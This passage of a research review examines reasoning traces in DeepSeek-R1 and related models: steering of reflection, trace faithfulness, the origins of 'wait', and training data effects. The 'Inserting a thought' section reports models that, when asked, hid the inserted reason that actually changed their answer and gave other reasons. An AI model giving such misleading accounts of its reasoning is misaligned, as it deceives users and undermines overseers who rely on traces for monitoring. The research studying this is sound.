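Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with the reflection features from their autoencoder. On the 2025 AIME, the smallest distilled R1 model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps without steering. The average fell to 58.6 with the strongest negative steering and rose to 166.9 with the strongest positive steering. Features learned from mathematics also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

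*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested whether one backtracking vector works only by directly making words like "wait" more likely, and found that this did not explain its effect. So at least some labels correspond to something in the model that researchers can control.

When Zhang and colleagues steered the same small model towards confidence, its reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and its backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Most of the reflection seems to have been unnecessary, but a test this small could easily miss a moderate loss of accuracy.

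Zhao and colleagues ran the steering experiment that bears most directly on whether verification steps actually check the model's work. They put errors into the earlier steps of traces and took the cases where the model gave a wrong answer even though its trace contained a correct self-check. They then steered the activations on the check in a direction typical of high-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, the model reached the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The text of the check was the same with and without steering, so an annotator would have given it the same label whether the model used it or ignored it.

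### Inserting a thought

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists that nearly always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the trace, written as the model's own thought, that gave either an extreme reason to leave Einstein out (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have exploited his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They used 50 such requests, with 100 responses per model in each condition.

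| | R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lists with the expected item** | | | |
| Nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| **Explanations that gave the inserted reason** | | | |
| Extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

One sentence usually changed the list, so the models do use the content of their traces. They disclosed this influence much less often, typically giving other reasons, such as a diversity of fields. Some of the disclosure rates may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question after every response, including those that mentioned the item, which made up 44% of responses for R1 with a plausible reason.

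Hao and colleagues present the result as a warning about alignment, but it counts in favour of traces in one respect, because anyone who read the trace would have found the real reason Einstein was missing. The misleading account came later, when someone asked. The experiment can't show that R1's own sentences are as influential, since an order to leave something out is far more forceful than a typical "Let me check".

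### Working steps or imitated thought?

Researchers who treat traces as working steps can cite the insertion results, the GPQA questions where the answer emerged only as R1 wrote, and sentences like number 13. Kambhampati and colleagues draw on different evidence, from transformers they trained to find paths through mazes. The trace for each maze was the record of a standard search algorithm. Models trained with every trace swapped for one from another maze did about as well as models trained on the correct traces, and accuracy dipped only when the researchers mixed the two kinds. A swapped trace cannot describe how to solve the maze it is paired with, so the models must have benefited in some other way. The researchers suggest that a trace may work like extra prompt text that happens to make a right answer more likely.

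The maze results show that a trace can help without being valid reasoning. They are weaker evidence about R1, which learned by producing its own traces and being rewarded for right answers, not by imitating another program's records. For R1, the insertion experiment shows that a sentence's meaning can matter, because the item that went missing was the one the sentence named.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that an "aha" in a trace cannot mark a sudden realisation, because a model has no internal state that could change in that way. Boppana and colleagues describe a case that suggests otherwise. On a question about Python 3, the probe predicted with about 90% confidence that R1 would choose the option that would be right for Python 2. The prediction switched at about the point where R1 wrote about the difference between the versions. But this is one example, and the general pattern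 was inconsistent.

The connections a reader sees in a trace may also not be the ones the model uses. Lee and colleagues compared the links in their graphs of QwQ's traces with a measure from *Thought Anchors*. The measure is calculated by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much each later step changes. It predicted the links no better than assuming that each step depends on the nearest ones. Either QwQ's computation doesn't follow the structure of its text, or the measure is too noisy to detect it.

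The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve answers, and they explicitly exempt studies like that of Bogdan and colleagues from their criticism. They object to using traces as explanations for users, and cite an experiment in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers. *Beyond Semantics* also warns against relying on traces for safety monitoring without better evidence that they match the model's computation. That caution is well founded for easy questions, where R1 often had its answer long before the text revealed it, but less so for hard ones.

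A step can also be useful for a reason unrelated to its wording. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on Qwen3-8B's traces, cut off at the first answer in one version and at the sixth in another, with the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longer traces, which were full of rechecking, were 4.05 percentage points more accurate. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

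## What training records say about where the stages come from

Kang and colleagues' small models learned to recheck their work by imitating another model's traces. R1's rechecking has three possible sources. Reinforcement learning may have produced it, because rechecking led to more right answers and so to more reward. The base model may already have learned it from human writing. Or DeepSeek may have introduced it by choosing and editing the traces that R1 learned from. More than one of these could be true, and the source could differ from stage to stage.

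### R1-Zero's training record

The case that the model discovered the stages itself rests on R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, without edited traces. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. To track reflection, DeepSeek counted ten words that three experts had settled on as signs of it, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

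DeepSeek calls this change an "aha moment", after a line in a trace from partway through training, in which R1-Zero is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. R1-Zero squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again with the same steps, and the printed excerpt ends before showing whether the restart helped. Marjanović and colleagues link this behaviour to the reconsideration they label in R1's reasoning.

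The word counts are also hard to interpret. "But" and "however" occur in any long argument, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether it adjusted the counts for response length. If responses grew more than sevenfold, R1-Zero was using these words less often relative to length by the end. The spikes in "wait" also came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped.

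Reflection increased in other training runs, but the timing differed. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports self-reflection by step 10 and a slow increase in words such as "check" over 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking early in training but clear reflection and backtracking later.

### Longer traces without better reasoning

Part of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm. R1-Zero's algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

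A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives a right attempt a score of +1.73 and a wrong one a score of −0.58. Training makes text with a positive score more likely and text with a negative score less likely.

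*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO then divides each score by the length of the attempt. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed both divisions while training a small Qwen model, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. Whether this bias affected R1-Zero is uncertain, because DeepSeek's published formula does not include the division by length.

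### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also found a fair amount of reflection in V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, when they gave it 500 competition-style problems in R1-Zero's prompt format. On a question about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another of their examples, "Aha!" introduces the next line of trigonometry rather than a reconsideration. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

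*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found similar phrases in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, before reinforcement learning. The phrases were more common in two models trained with reinforcement learning, whose accuracy on responses containing them was slightly lower (about 19% against 20%). The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so it can't show that reflection reduced accuracy.

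V3-Base could have learned to write this way from its training text. DeepSeek states in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it trained the model only on web pages and e-books. It adds that the math and code in them exposed the model to a lot of reasoning, and that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified what data it had used after comments from peer reviewers. V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI introduced o1, so the OpenAI answers presumably came from non-reasoning models, which are an unlikely source for phrases like "Wait, I'm overthinking".

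### The history of one word

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 models and training checkpoints in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They counted a model as using the word if its output contained it at least once per 20,000 tokens on average.

| Training | Models that use "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, from a base that lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
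| Imitation of reasoning traces, from a base that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved their accuracy on MATH-500 by a median of 42.9 percentage points without relying on the word "wait". One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

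OLMo-3 is an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. It produced "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its initial training on general text, and 4.03 times after a second stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4, but a different reinforcement learning recipe applied to the same base model slightly lowered it. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 traces to write "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared from its output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

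R1-Zero may resemble the one exception in the first row, a model that used "wait" regularly after reinforcement learning although its base wrote it only once in 434,190 tokens. V3-Base could also write the word, so R1-Zero's training had an existing behavior to amplify. But Kou and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and V3-Base has 671 billion, so their results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can create such habits at a larger scale.

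A model can also reconsider without writing "wait". Experts labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 for Kou and colleagues, and their labels imply that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences during reinforcement learning. The sample is small, but it suggests that training increased the behaviour as well as the use of the word. However, a language model's labels for the same sentences imply that revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9%.

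### Four behaviours and a number game

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model already does, its results should depend on how the model behaves before training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* with four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the desired result).

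They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often than Llama.

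Gandhi and colleagues then "primed" the models by first training them on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen behaviours. Llama later matched Qwen when the examples included backtracking. It stayed at about 30% to 35% with two control sets, one with empty traces and one with placeholder text as long as the real traces, so extra length alone did not help. Llama did as well when primed only with solutions that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers as it did with correct solutions.

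The result with wrong answers is the most informative, because Llama can't have gained from copying correct solutions and must have gained from how the solutions proceeded. Reinforcement learning could then reward the attempts in which backtracking happened to lead to the target, which it can't do if the model never backtracks.

The priming examples came from Countdown itself, so the researchers also tried more general text. They had a language model find mathematical web documents that contained the behaviours and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. They made a control set from documents that largely lacked the behaviours. Llama improved at Countdown about as much as Qwen did after training on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, but it improved little after training on the control set.

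Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours help cause self-improvement. Their experiments support this for Countdown, which is solved mostly by trying and rejecting combinations, but only in two small models. After they primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made it backtrack and verify more but set fewer subgoals and chain backward less. Another task might favour a different mix of behaviours.

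Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It was still checking, but an annotator looking for explicit checks would have reported a decline in verification.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff and colleagues asked whether training adds new kinds of reasoning step or teaches a model when to use the ones it has. They used their autoencoder's categories to build a hybrid from a base model and the reasoning model trained from it:

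1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and selects a category of reasoning step.
3. A program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

Gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

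On MATH-500, for instance, the base model of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. The averages below cover three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning models | Training | Tokens steered | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models | Reinforcement learning | 5–12% | 76% |
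| Four distilled R1 models | Imitation of R1's outputs | 12–24% | 8.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 22–29% | 20% |

(Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled models, which appears to include QwQ.)

The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones. The kind of step mattered, since choosing the category at random cut the share of the gap recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs they tested. However, the reasoning model ran alongside the base model throughout and determined where to steer it, so the base model was not reasoning alone. The researchers had also trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's token choices. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models might reflect a weakness in the vectors. On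 the two harder sets of problems, the two largest reinforcement-trained models recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap.

Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, and none of it when given R1-Zero's prompt format. A model that scores badly because of its prompt format can improve a lot by learning to respond to that format.

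The steering results also apply least to the models most like R1. Steering mostly failed to reproduce the gains of the distilled models, which use "wait" constantly. In contrast, Open-Reasoner-Zero's traces almost never contain the word, and Kou and colleagues found no similar phrase in its place.

### What DeepSeek's curated data added

The edited starter traces influenced R1 through about 600,000 reasoning examples used in its later training. DeepSeek generated these examples with a model that had already learned from the starter traces. DeepSeek filtered out traces with long paragraphs or blocks of code, among others. This probably affected later taxonomies, because many researchers treat a paragraph as one step.

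One training example that DeepSeek prints contains all four stages. It opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem where I need to find" and restates the task. The next part begins with "let me break this down" and is a long calculation that arrives at n = 12. The trace continues with "Before I conclude, let me verify", a check of the result, and the conclusion that 12 "must be the one". R1 could have learned the sequence from examples like this. It could also have learned to write at length from the mathematics examples, which averaged 6,094 tokens.

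After training on the starter traces, an intermediate version of R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME mathematics exam, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1, 75.8% to 71.5%. Strong performance therefore did not require R1's conversational style.

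Almost all of these taxonomies describe R1 or later models, not R1-Zero. Because DeepSeek selected for human-like stages in R1, finding them in its traces can't show that R1 developed them on its own. R1-Zero's training record is better evidence of independent development, though its base model was trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

### What each explanation predicts

| Main source of the stages | What should happen in models trained differently |
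|---|---|
| Discovery by reinforcement learning | The same stages should develop from very different base models, without example traces |
| Human text | Base models should show the steps already, and those that have seen more of them should gain more from reinforcement learning |
| Data selection | Models that imitate different traces should reason in different styles, even if they are equally accurate |

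Llama's poor result at Countdown and the 17 models that improved without starting to use "wait" are evidence against the strong form of the discovery account. However, reinforcement learning does seem to make reconsideration more frequent in models that already reconsider occasionally.

The evidence for human text is stronger, because Gandhi and colleagues changed the text and saw the effect. DeepSeek objects that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, and Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification were rare in 200,000 mathematical documents. But even a rare habit would appear many times in the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base.

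Data selection best explains the wording of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero and R1 started from the same base model and score about the same on AIME, yet only R1 has the conversational voice that DeepSeek selected for. Selection less clearly explains the order of the stages, since most written solutions state the problem before solving it and check the answer last.

Researchers could test this by applying the four-stage scheme to R1-Zero, which Liu and colleagues ran themselves. If its traces also had one long first cycle followed by shorter reconsiderations, DeepSeek's editing could not have created that pattern. For a stricter test, researchers could train copies of one base model on the same solutions, edited into a different order for each copy, and see whether reinforcement learning led them all to the same order.
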